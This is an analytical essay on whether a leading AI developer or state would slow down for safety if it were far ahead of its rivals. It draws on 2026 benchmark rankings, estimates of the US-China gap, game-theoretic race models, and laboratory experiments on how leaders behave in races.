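# Does an AI developer that is ahead stop racing? Pressure on a leader from perceived challengers

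## The argument that a lead lets a developer slow down

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems. In the United States they are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Meta and xAI some way behind. In China they are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI. Testing a model for dangerous abilities, guarding it against theft and learning how to keep it under control take time and money, and a company that spends longer on this than its rivals may lose customers or fall behind. Many people who worry about AI therefore worry about the competition between developers. One proposed remedy is for a single developer or state to be so far ahead that no rival puts pressure on it.

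The reasoning behind that remedy has four steps:

1. Developers skimp on safety because their rivals are close.
2. A leader with a long lead has no close rival.
3. So such a leader can afford to slow down and take care.
4. So it will.

Many people in the AI industry say that close rivals make developers rush. In September 2026 Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described executives and researchers who believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own, and who want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument about countries, saying that America cannot pause because China won't. Such testimony is weak evidence, because a company that wanted to go fast for the money would also blame its rivals. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who contrasts the industry's warnings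 with OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Formal models of races allow a stricter test of the claim.

Even if developers hurry because they have close rivals, those rivals might be one cause of haste among several, or nearly the only one. Removing them would bring the pace down to what a careful developer would choose only if they are nearly the only cause.

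The step from "can slow down" to "will slow down" therefore needs more support than the rest of the argument. A lead gives a developer spare time, which it can use for safety work, for extending the lead, or for something else. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), OpenAI led mostly unchallenged for three years after it released ChatGPT, and in that time its plans included video, wearable devices, advertising, shopping agents and a social network. To conclude that a leader will slow down, one has to add several assumptions that being ahead doesn't guarantee: that the leader knows its lead is long, expects it to last, prefers caution to the other uses of its time, and can get its investors and staff to agree.

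A lead can even be a reason to hurry. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, put the American lead over China at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). He treated the lead as something to defend rather than as the time to slow down that the argument for a single leader assumes.

### Leads, dominance and racing

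The leader is the developer or state with the most capable AI system, whether or not it has released that system. Everyone behind is a follower, or challenger. A perceived challenger is one the leader believes could catch up, whether or not it actually could. The lead is the time the nearest follower would need to reach the leader's present capability, usually given in months. A developer with a lead of one week is therefore still the leader, even though it has a close rival.

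What the argument needs is a dominant leader: one that would stay ahead over the period in question even if it worked at the pace it thinks safe. Some simple arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Suppose the leader and its nearest follower have been advancing equally fast and the lead is L months. The leader now drops to a fraction s of its old speed, while the follower carries on as before. Each month the follower closes the gap by 1 − s months' worth of progress, so it draws level after

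T = L / (1 − s)

months. A leader seven months ahead that halves its speed has 14 months before the follower arrives. If it stops completely, it has seven. A leader seven weeks ahead that halves its speed has 14 weeks. Whether a given lead makes for dominance therefore depends on how long the careful period has to last, which nobody knows in advance. The formula also assumes that the follower's speed has nothing to do with the leader's, and that is doubtful wherever followers learn from the leader's models: a follower that copies will have less to copy.

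Racing means developing faster, and accepting more risk, than the developer would choose if it had no rivals, so a company alone in its field cannot be racing, however fast it goes. A long lead might therefore end the race without slowing the leader down, since some pressure to move fast may remain even when no close competitor exists. If this residual pressure is strong, a dominant leader will hurry too.

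The newsletter ChinaTalk distinguishes two policies that are often called "slowing down". The first, pacing, restricts what goes into new models, for instance by capping computing power or limiting the use of AI to automate AI research, so that capabilities grow more slowly and safety work can keep up. Under the second, developers keep building at full speed but hold each finished model back for longer before release. This may protect the public from an untested product, but capabilities inside the company grow as fast as before. The argument for a single leader is that a lead would allow pacing, so a delayed launch is weak evidence for that argument.

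### If the rivals vanished

One way to test whether rivals are making a leading developer hurry is to imagine that they all disappeared and the developer knew it. If it would then slow down, its haste came from rivals, though they need not have been close behind, since a leader can hurry because it overestimates a challenger. If it would continue at the same speed, its haste has another source, and a longer lead won't slow it down.

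Six pressures could keep a leader moving fast when it has no close competitor. It may think its rivals are closer than they are. It may fear leapfrogging, in which a follower overtakes it by a different or much cheaper method without repeating the leader's steps. Followers may steal or copy its work. Its lead may be shrinking, which gives it a reason to use the advantage before losing it. Investors may demand revenue. Its own teams may compete with each other. The first four pressures would disappear if the leader had no rivals, but the demand for revenue and the competition between teams would remain.

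The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better intelligence can reassure a leader that overestimates a follower, and better security can reassure one that fears theft, but neither relieves the pressure on a company that has promised its investors growth.

In practice, the motives for racing are mixed. Second Thoughts observes that some in the AI industry are racing to beat the competition and some are just racing to make money, and one company can easily do both. Without rivals, some of the pressure for revenue would presumably ease, since customers would have nowhere else to go, but the company would still have investors and data centre bills. No one can remove a developer's rivals to see what it would do, so the evidence has to come indirectly from how leaders behaved with a long lead compared with a short one, or after a feared rival turned out not to exist. Leaders' own accounts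 of their motives deserve less weight. Taken at face value, Bessent's remark implies that America could pause if China were not competing, but not that it would.

### Who is ahead in December 2026

The three big American developers all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, and three versions of Google's Gemini 4 to between 10 and 18 November.

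Which company leads depends on the measure. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Fable 5.2 moved past Gemini 4 Carbon with 65 points, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that the frontier had "changed hands again". But the blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable leads only at its maximum setting, which is expensive to run. At the next setting down, the top models tie at 62. Thezvi adds that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite published by the research group Epoch AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also places these two models at the top of that index.

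Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, gives a different order again. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces its ranking for 23 to 29 November, in which Gemini 4 Carbon is first overall and Fable 5.2 eighth. For front-end web development, Fable 5.2 is first and Carbon fourth. These votes record what users like, which is not the same as what a model can do.

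The companies' own comparisons do little to show which developer is ahead. OpenAI put Astra 5.5 percentage points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports results in which Fable 5.2 beat Gemini 4 Carbon in coding, 69.9% to 61.2%, but trailed it in business workflows, 51.4% to 53.9%.

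These margins can be roughly converted into time, because Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's then-new GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 164 in September 2026, a gap of a little under two months of progress. Astra led because of mathematics. It trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering, and AI research is mostly software work. In June, Epoch AI had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Anthropic's Fable 5 at 161.0, a gap of about a week, with a margin of error of several points on each score.

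The lead among AI models now changes hands more often than it did in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for roughly a year from March 2023, according to Epoch AI data through June 2026 reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The next-longest leader, OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median model has stayed on top for about seven weeks. The Decoder suggests that GPT-4 may have been an outlier that rivals needed a year to match, and that competition has also become fiercer, with smaller jumps following each other faster.

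The seven-week figure is for models. Companies may stay on top somewhat longer, because a company can replace its own leading model. OpenAI appears to have done so in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro outscored GPT-5.4 Pro. Still, the order among companies is unstable and hard to forecast. In May 2026 Second Thoughts judged OpenAI against Anthropic "too close to call" and thought Google unable to keep pace with either, though it warned against counting Google out. It saw no obvious reason to expect a cutting-edge general model from Meta. By the end of November Google held the top three places in Arena's overall ranking, and Meta's Muse Wonder had the same score as the third-place model.

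All these rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. OpenAI revealed in September that it had an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, Axios reported. According to ChinaTalk, both OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models in-house for months. Public models are only weeks apart, so outsiders cannot be sure which company is ahead, and the companies may not be sure either.

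The gap between countries has been steadier. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average between 2023 and December 2025, when its data end, and that the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Its later scores are consistent with this, as Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored almost level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025.

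Other estimates move around that average. In July 2026 Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) set Moonshot's new Kimi K3 against the usual estimates of six to 12 months, and against a US government assessment from April that had DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, and Axios suggested that the American cushion might have collapsed. It had not, or not for long. Around the start of December 80,000 Hours put China's best models six and a half months behind. ChinaTalk says six to seven, and its author would add two months for the models that American companies have not released, which makes about nine. (Without what Chinese developers gain by following American work, the newsletter's figure is 13 to 14.)

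Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* also gives a figure of nine months, but as a projection of what tighter chip controls and barriers to copying might do. Its measured evidence is the Artificial Analysis index, on which Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Part of that gap comes from a recent change in how Artificial Analysis computes the index.

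Two other estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone may download. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. On general capability, Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by only four months on average since January 2026. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, so that figure does not fit well with a national gap of six or seven months, which is a reason not to treat any of these estimates as exact.

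No company, then, is a dominant leader. A developer whose nearest rival is weeks behind, and which may not know whether it is ahead, cannot show what a developer would do with a secure lead. The United States is closer to having one. At half speed, its lead of seven to nine months would last 14 to 18 months by the formula above, and ChinaTalk argues that America would lose part of its lead by slowing down, but probably not all of it, because Chinese developers would have less to follow. These are reasons to think that a leader can slow down. Evidence on whether it will has to come from what AI companies have done with short leads, how Washington treats its longer lead over China, and other technologies in which someone was once far ahead.

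## What models of races predict for the party in front

In most formal models of races, two or more players choose how hard to work, each knowing that the others are choosing too. The modeller looks for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no player could improve on by changing only its own. An equilibrium shows what would be in a leader's interest under the model's assumptions. Models differ on whether a leader should ease off, and much of the difference comes from what each leaves out.

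### A lead as room for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) has the model closest to the argument for a single leader. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability s.

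*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which a team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1 and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e ("enmity") measures how much the team minds losing. If e is 0.4, a rival's safe win is 40% as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, because its expected payoff is simply s, but the second team limits how far it can go. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, and that is then its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore tempting only when s is greater than Δ/e, and the leader chooses

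s = Δ / e

up to the point where its lead reaches e, after which it chooses complete safety. With e at 0.4, a lead of 0.1 leaves a 75% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.2 brings it down to 50%, and a lead of 0.4 removes it.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum μ, the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), so each added team tends to leave the leader less room for safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, extra teams are most dangerous when risk-taking matters more than skill. Lower enmity reduces the danger. Bova and colleagues study a pledge by the winner to give away part of any enormous profits, which would make losing less bad. If firms pledged half, and considered the donations 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity would effectively fall from 0.4 to 0.25, and a lead of 0.25 would be enough for complete safety.

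So a longer lead makes the leader in this model more careful, as the argument for a single leader requires. But the model assumes that the prize is worth the same whenever it arrives and that speed only helps a team win. It leaves out pressures that would remain without rivals, such as revenue, so a team without rivals has no reason to choose anything less than complete safety.

### Head starts and leapfrogging

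Economists had already studied how a head start affects a patent race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with two firms whose chance of making a discovery depends only on how long they have worked on it. The patent would cover the costs of one firm, but not of two if both carry on to the end. One firm starts slightly earlier. Neither can speed up, so the late starter always has less experience, though it might still win by luck.

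The follower gives up at once, however small the leader's head start. At some point the leader will have enough experience to expect a profit even with the follower still in the race, while the follower would still lose money by staying. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend anything before then.

The result depends on the follower never being able to get ahead. In a second version the work has two stages, and a follower that is lucky in the first can jump in front. It may then be worth competing even from behind. (Fudenberg and colleagues call any such overtaking in accumulated progress leapfrogging, whether or not the follower uses a different method.)

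A third version describes the leader's pace. The firms need a fixed number of steps to finish. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost, and it sees its rival's choice only afterwards. The outcome depends on the gap:

- A follower two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader continues at the slow, cheap pace.
- When the gap is one step, the follower randomises between giving up and taking two steps, and the leader randomises between one step and two.
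- When the firms are level, both take two steps, provided that the finish is not too far away.

In these models of races, a leader slows down to save money if its lead is more than the follower could make up before the leader noticed. That condition is hard to meet at the AI frontier, where leads are short and rivals' best AI systems are often hidden.

A bigger prize makes a leader with a narrow lead less likely to slow down. Suppose that the patent is worth 20, that two steps cost 3, and that the leader needs three more steps and the follower four. Under the paper's formulas, the leader takes the slow pace with probability 3/7, or 43%. If the patent is worth 40, the probability drops to 3/17, or 18%, because the follower has more to gain from catching up. With a gap of two steps, a bigger prize changes nothing, because the follower has already dropped out.

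### Who works harder

Rasmusen's *A Theory of Rivalry* (1989) models two players who compete over several periods for shares of a fixed prize. Both work hardest when they are level, because each can then take the lead or lose it to the other. When one is ahead, the leader works harder than the follower, except in the last period, when they work equally hard.

The leader makes extra effort to avoid a level contest. If the follower catches up, both players have to compete hard in the next period. The follower gains a better position, but the effort this contest requires reduces its reward for catching up. By staying ahead, the leader keeps its better position and also avoids the contest.

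Rasmusen abandoned the paper while it was still a draft. According to a note in its appendix, a crucial step in the proof for longer games is flawed, but his proof for two periods doesn't use that step. He also reports the same pattern in 1987 work by Grossman and Shapiro, where the leader spends more for the simpler reason that it is nearer the finishing line. He considers a 1987 model by Harris and Vickers one of the closest to his own.

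Other economists reached the opposite conclusion. In a 1985 model by Reinganum, which Rasmusen describes, the firm that owns the current technology spends less on the next one than its challengers do, because a new invention would replace revenue it already has, while a challenger has no such revenue to lose. In the model, winning the last race also gives the firm no advantage in the next. An AI company does have such an advantage if its current AI model helps it build the next one.

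These results are consistent with the claim that a lead relieves pressure, because a leader that works harder than its follower may still work less hard than it would in an even race. But they mean that the relief is only partial as long as there is a follower. Rasmusen's fixed prize excludes any work a player would do for its own sake, so everything the leader does in his model is a response to its rival.

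Pressure on the leader does not always fall as the gap widens. *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models two firms that innovate repeatedly. In the model, competition is generally not fiercest when the firms are closest. A firm that is behind invests to regain the lead and to stop its rival from getting too far ahead, while a firm that is sufficiently ahead invests to outstrip its rival and make its lead last. If AI developers behave like these firms, a moderately long lead may be a dangerous stage, because a final effort could put the leader out of its rival's reach.

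### Two firms and a shared disaster

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model a race in which both firms share a risk of disaster and can change speed at any time. They wanted to know when profit-seeking AI companies would slow down without government intervention. The patent models, by contrast, include no disaster, and the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety only once.

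Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Neither firm is in danger while the more capable one is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both face the same risk of disaster, which may increase with the distance from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g.

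Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB), with α greater than β.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. The firm discounts future profit at rate r. The effective hazard, λ, is the constant hazard at which running at full speed from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual hazard.

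Take two firms that are level with each other and with the threshold. For each unit of current profit, the future is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) if both go at full speed for ever, and

1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both pace for ever.

Pacing is worth more when λ is above the lower cut-off, (1 − g)(α − β). The factor 1 − g is the speed that the firms give up, and α − β is the profit growth that this speed would have brought if both had advanced.

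If a leader paces while its rival goes at full speed, it faces no hazard as long as it stays ahead, and its profit grows at rate gα − β. If that could last forever, it would be worth 1 / (r + β − gα), which exceeds the value of full speed when λ is above (1 − g)α. This upper cut-off is higher than the first because a firm that slows down alone gives up some of its own growth without benefiting from any restraint by its rival.

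Fudenberg and Koh prove that the two cut-offs divide the possibilities into three, counting equilibria in which firms respond only to the current position:

- Below the lower cut-off, full speed by both firms is an equilibrium, and firms that start level on the threshold can't sustain permanent pacing.
- Between the cut-offs, full speed and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above the upper cut-off, pacing is an equilibrium and full speed by both is not.

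In the pacing equilibrium, only the leader keeps to the safe pace at first. The follower goes at full speed until it has erased the leader's whole lead, and then it slows to the safe pace too. No leader in this model is dominant, because a follower at full speed always catches a leader at the safe pace.

#### A worked example

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2. These values give cut-offs of 0.5 and 1.0 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader starts on the threshold at a capability of 0.20, and the follower starts at 0.10. If the leader paces and the follower goes at full speed, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time.

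During that time the leader's profit stays constant, because its own progress adds exactly what the follower's progress takes away. The discounted value of this period is 0.1504 per unit of initial profit. If the rival never slows down, the leader returns to full speed as soon as they are level. The future is worth 0.3448 from that moment, or 0.1892 discounted to the start, which brings the total to 0.3396. Full speed from the start would have been worth 0.3448, so against such a rival the leader does better by not slowing down.

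If the rival would pace after catching up, the future from that moment is worth 0.4, and the total rises to about 0.3699. That makes slowing down the better choice by about 7%. The two cases differ only in the rival's later behaviour, with the same technology, danger and lead in both.

The same formulas show what happens with longer leads, and with an effective hazard of 1.2, which is above the upper cut-off.

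| What the leader does | Hazard 0.9, rival never slows | Hazard 0.9, rival paces once level | Hazard 1.2, rival never slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed from the start | 0.3448 | 0.3448 | 0.3125 |
| Paces until caught, lead 0.10 | 0.3396 | 0.3699 | 0.3219 |
| Paces until caught, lead 0.20 | 0.3368 | 0.3534 | 0.3271 |
| Paces until caught, lead 0.30 | 0.3352 | 0.3444 | 0.3299 |

Between the cut-offs, a longer lead makes slowing down less attractive, because the leader's reward for slowing down is the period of joint pacing, which cannot begin until the follower has caught up. With a lead of 0.30, the wait is so long that the leader does slightly better at full speed, even though the rival would eventually cooperate. Above the upper cut-off, the quiet period in front is worth more than full speed, so the leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does. A longer lead then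 makes slowing down more attractive, because it gives the leader more of that period.

The model weakens the argument for a single leader, because in it a long lead encourages care only when the leader already thinks the danger is high compared with the profit it would forgo. The model's units are arbitrary, so its leads can't be converted into months, and nobody knows whether the real danger is above or below its cut-offs.

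The leader's behaviour also depends on the starting position. If the frontier is already somewhat above the threshold, the leader may stop and wait, or press on briefly before stopping. If safety is far behind, the leader goes at full speed forever, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth while the danger continued. Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms favour pacing. A delay before rivals can see new capabilities makes pacing harder to sustain.

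#### The same firm without a rival

The profit formula also shows what a leader would do if its rival vanished. With the rival's capability fixed, the firm's profit grows at rate α at full speed and at gα when it paces. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 everywhere above the threshold and the other numbers stay the same. Full speed is then worth 1 / (3 − 2 + 0.9), or 0.526, and pacing is worth 1 / (3 − 1), or 0.5, so the firm goes at full speed even with nobody behind it. At the same hazard, two level firms could sustain pacing, because each would benefit from the other's restraint.

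The answer changes if the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's example. Full speed is then worth about 0.472 to a firm without a rival, and the firm prefers to pace. So whether a lone developer slows down depends on how quickly the danger grows as capabilities get further ahead of safety. Unlike in *Racing to the Precipice*, a developer without a rival still faces some pressure here, because better AI systems earn more money whether or not anyone else is making them.

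### When the racers are states

Fudenberg and Koh model firms, though they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A firm that is behind in a patent race gives up when it expects to lose money, which lets the leader slow down. But a state that fears domination by its rival has less reason to give up.

Rasmusen applies his model to arms races and expects the nation that is ahead to spend more than the one behind, with both spending most when they are close. He says the model no longer fits if extra warheads stop adding to a nation's power beyond some number, since the leader then has no reason to go past that number. No one knows whether AI capabilities have such a limit.

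Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues are more hopeful about a state in front in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In their model, two states each choose whether to press on towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant field) or pause to maximise safety. If a state that pressed on wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both. A state that paused wins safely, but pausing sets it back 0.15 on the scale that measures the capability gap. A wider gap makes the state in front more likely to win.

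Four kinds of outcome are possible. Both states may pause, both may press on, or each may be willing to pause if it trusts the other to do so. In the fourth, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", the front-runner pauses because it will probably win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard presses on because it sees a small chance of overtaking a careful opponent.

In their formulas, whether a state would pause while its rival presses on depends strongly on the gap between them. If the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about the technology, a state at parity would pause only if a catastrophe were at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good. For a front-runner with a gap of 0.2, that threshold falls to about 1.4. With a gap of 0.3, the front-runner pauses however mild a catastrophe would be. Pausing lowers its chance of winning from 95% to 82% and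 the risk of catastrophe from 15% to under 3%. The laggard, meanwhile, keeps going unless it thinks a catastrophe would be about 3.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

The argument for a single leader works well here because a pause sets the leader back by a fixed amount. A front-runner that is 0.3 ahead loses 0.15 and is still in front. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the loss keeps growing for as long as the leader holds back. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a race with repeated moves would be more realistic than the single choice in their model, and that a country is not a single rational player. An American president who faces an election within four years may have reasons to hurry that do not come from China.

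### Restraint by one laboratory

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built a numerical model of a race between three AI laboratories. It covers the period from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI models more capable. A laboratory that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain.

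In Gan's model, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe when the laboratories compete. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, it would last 69 months and the probability would be 4.1%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations.

If one laboratory adopts the slower pace on its own, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. The rivals' response depends on how the prize is divided, and they may not slow down at all. Gan's result is for laboratories that start level. A leader far in front would presumably have more influence on the total risk, since it alone would be operating the most dangerous systems.

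Gan also separates two reasons for haste. One is the contest for the prize, and the other is that each of the three laboratories counts only about a third of the hazard its own speed adds, because the rest falls on the other two. Removing the contest first eliminates over 90% of the difference in catastrophe probability between competition and the common rule. When he averages over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% if the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

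These figures, which appear to show that a leader without rivals would lose most of its reasons to hurry, depend on an assumption about the pace of research. Gan assumed that competing laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research, and then made the contest strong enough to produce that figure. Impatience and the shared hazard explain little of such a fast pace in his model, so the contest has to explain the rest. The laboratories' payoffs do not include income from customers. If real laboratories hurry partly for revenue, this method would count that haste as an effect of rivalry.

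In another of Gan's results, all laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule if every one of them published its findings about capabilities immediately. None could get ahead, so there would be no contest, and each would bear all the hazard its research added. He notes that real releases fall well short of this because they come late and laboratories keep some work private.

### The assumptions that decide the answer

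The pressure on a leader depends largely on whether a follower can jump past it. In Rasmusen's basic model, the follower can at most draw level in a single period, so the leader has time to respond. He also considers a version in which the follower can go from behind to ahead in one move. Then both players work equally hard in any given period, and the size of the lead doesn't affect how hard they work. A lead therefore protects the leader from followers who have to repeat its steps, but it doesn't relieve the pressure if a new method could overturn it at any moment.

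The risk a leader accepts also depends on how much of the harm it would bear. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs a firm only its own future profits. They point out that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they also counted some of the losses to society. Even Gan's common rule is based only on what the laboratories would lose. A developer with no rivals would bear all of the industry's losses, but a catastrophe would also harm billions of people who have no stake in the company, so the developer could still accept far more risk than the public would.

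The last assumption is about how the follower will respond, which the leader has to guess before slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a lead of 0.10, slowing down beats permanent full speed if the leader sees at least a 17% chance that the follower will pace after catching up. With a lead of 0.20, the leader needs to see a chance of at least about 48%. It learns whether it guessed right only when the follower has caught up.

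## How leaders behave in experiments and in ordinary industries

In a laboratory, researchers can decide who starts a race ahead, by how much, and what each player can see. Most such experiments measure effort. Players pay for progress towards a prize, and going fast endangers nobody, so the experiments can show whether a lead relieves pressure but not whether it makes the leader more careful about safety.

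### Races for a prize

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) ran a version of Fudenberg and colleagues' step-by-step patent race. Ninety-four people each played ten races against changing opponents, for a total of 470 races. In each round, players could see their rival's score and bought zero, one or two points of progress for 0, 0.2 or 0.8 units of money. The first to reach 16 points won 20 units. If both players invested in a round, each received an extra point, to represent what competitors learn from each other.

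Players put in the most effort when they were level, less when they led, and the least when they were behind. On the scale from 0 to 2, their average effort was 1.65, 1.47 and 0.84 in long races, and 1.76, 1.54 and 0.96 in short races. A lead therefore relieved the pressure, but leaders put in only 11% to 12% less effort than level players.

Theory puts every leader in the table below at low effort and every follower at none.

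| Gap in points | Leaders choosing high effort | Leaders choosing low effort | Followers choosing high effort | Followers choosing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 24% | 61% | 21% |
| 3 | 44% | 53% | 47% | 33% |
| 4 | 51% | 45% | 31% | 53% |

The leaders had some reason to keep racing. In theory, a leader can slow down because the follower has given up, but most followers in the experiment had not. If a leader two points ahead chose low effort and the follower chose high effort, the lead shrank to one point in a single round. The predicted pattern mostly appeared only at gaps of five points or more, where followers behaved as the theory predicts 94% of the time and leaders 72%.

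With practice, leaders who began with short races moved closer to the predicted slow pace in the second half of the session, but those who began with long races did not measurably change. Players also worked harder, by 0.81 on the scale from 0 to 2, after a round in which both had invested. Kassab and Xie think the extra point encouraged them, but people may equally keep working when they see that their rival is still in the race.

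An earlier experiment gave theory less support. Kassab and Xie report that in 2002 Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers's model of a patent race and found that leaders did not invest more than followers, and that investment did not change with the gap between them as the model predicted.

*Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) reports an experiment in which players competed for a series of prizes with no fixed end. In theory, small changes to the rules determine whether competition continues or one player gains a lasting lead, after which total research falls. The players' behavior depended much less on the rules than the theory predicts, and one player usually gained a lasting lead. The first write-up, *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (2006), found this in three of the four versions of the game and also found that players invested too much on average.

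Investment was highest when rivals were close. Breitmoser and colleagues could explain this with a model in which players respond imperfectly to the game's incentives, choosing better options more often than worse ones. They found that a wish to beat the other person had little to do with it. If so, a leader's extra effort in a close race should fade as its lead becomes secure.

Another well-known experiment is less informative about leaders than its subject suggests. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) paired 86 participants, mostly students in Zurich, and let them buy a chance to move up one technology step. The player in front earned 200 points a period and the follower earned nothing. When the two players were level, each earned 100 points in the version without competition and nothing in the version with full competition.

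With a long time horizon, full competition raised the investment of level players by about 10 percentage points, or 35%, because parity had become so unprofitable. It reduced the investment of followers by about 6 points, or 20%, because catching up would only have brought them to unprofitable parity. The rules did not allow the leader to invest. In a second experiment with 118 participants and 50 periods, leaders could invest, and fiercer competition made it more common for one player to be ahead. The results of that experiment don't report leaders' choices separately, so they don't show what leaders do once they are ahead.

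### A race with an unsafe option

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) report an online game completed by 340 people, each playing a company in a race against one other. In every round a player chose Safe, which moved the company one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 points more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but might suffer a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

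Both predictions the researchers had preregistered failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no measurable difference, and players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The results about position come from a later, exploratory analysis.

In the fullest regression, when both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% (p = 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). The coefficients imply a reduction of about 7% if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, and an increase of about 19% if the leader had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe. Without an adjustment for each player's first move, the 26% reduction falls to 21% and is no longer statistically significant. The simpler regressions do not show that a lead reduces Unsafe choices.

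Players' choices were more clearly linked to the rival's last move. For a player who was roughly level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 83% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race. The results still suggest that a leader's caution depends at least as much on what it sees its rival doing as on the length of its lead.

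The rules also gave leaders a reason for caution that followers lacked, because only a winner could suffer the setback. Someone who chose Unsafe in most rounds and still lost kept all the points from those rounds. In a real AI race, a careless follower could cause a catastrophe that harms the leader and everyone else.

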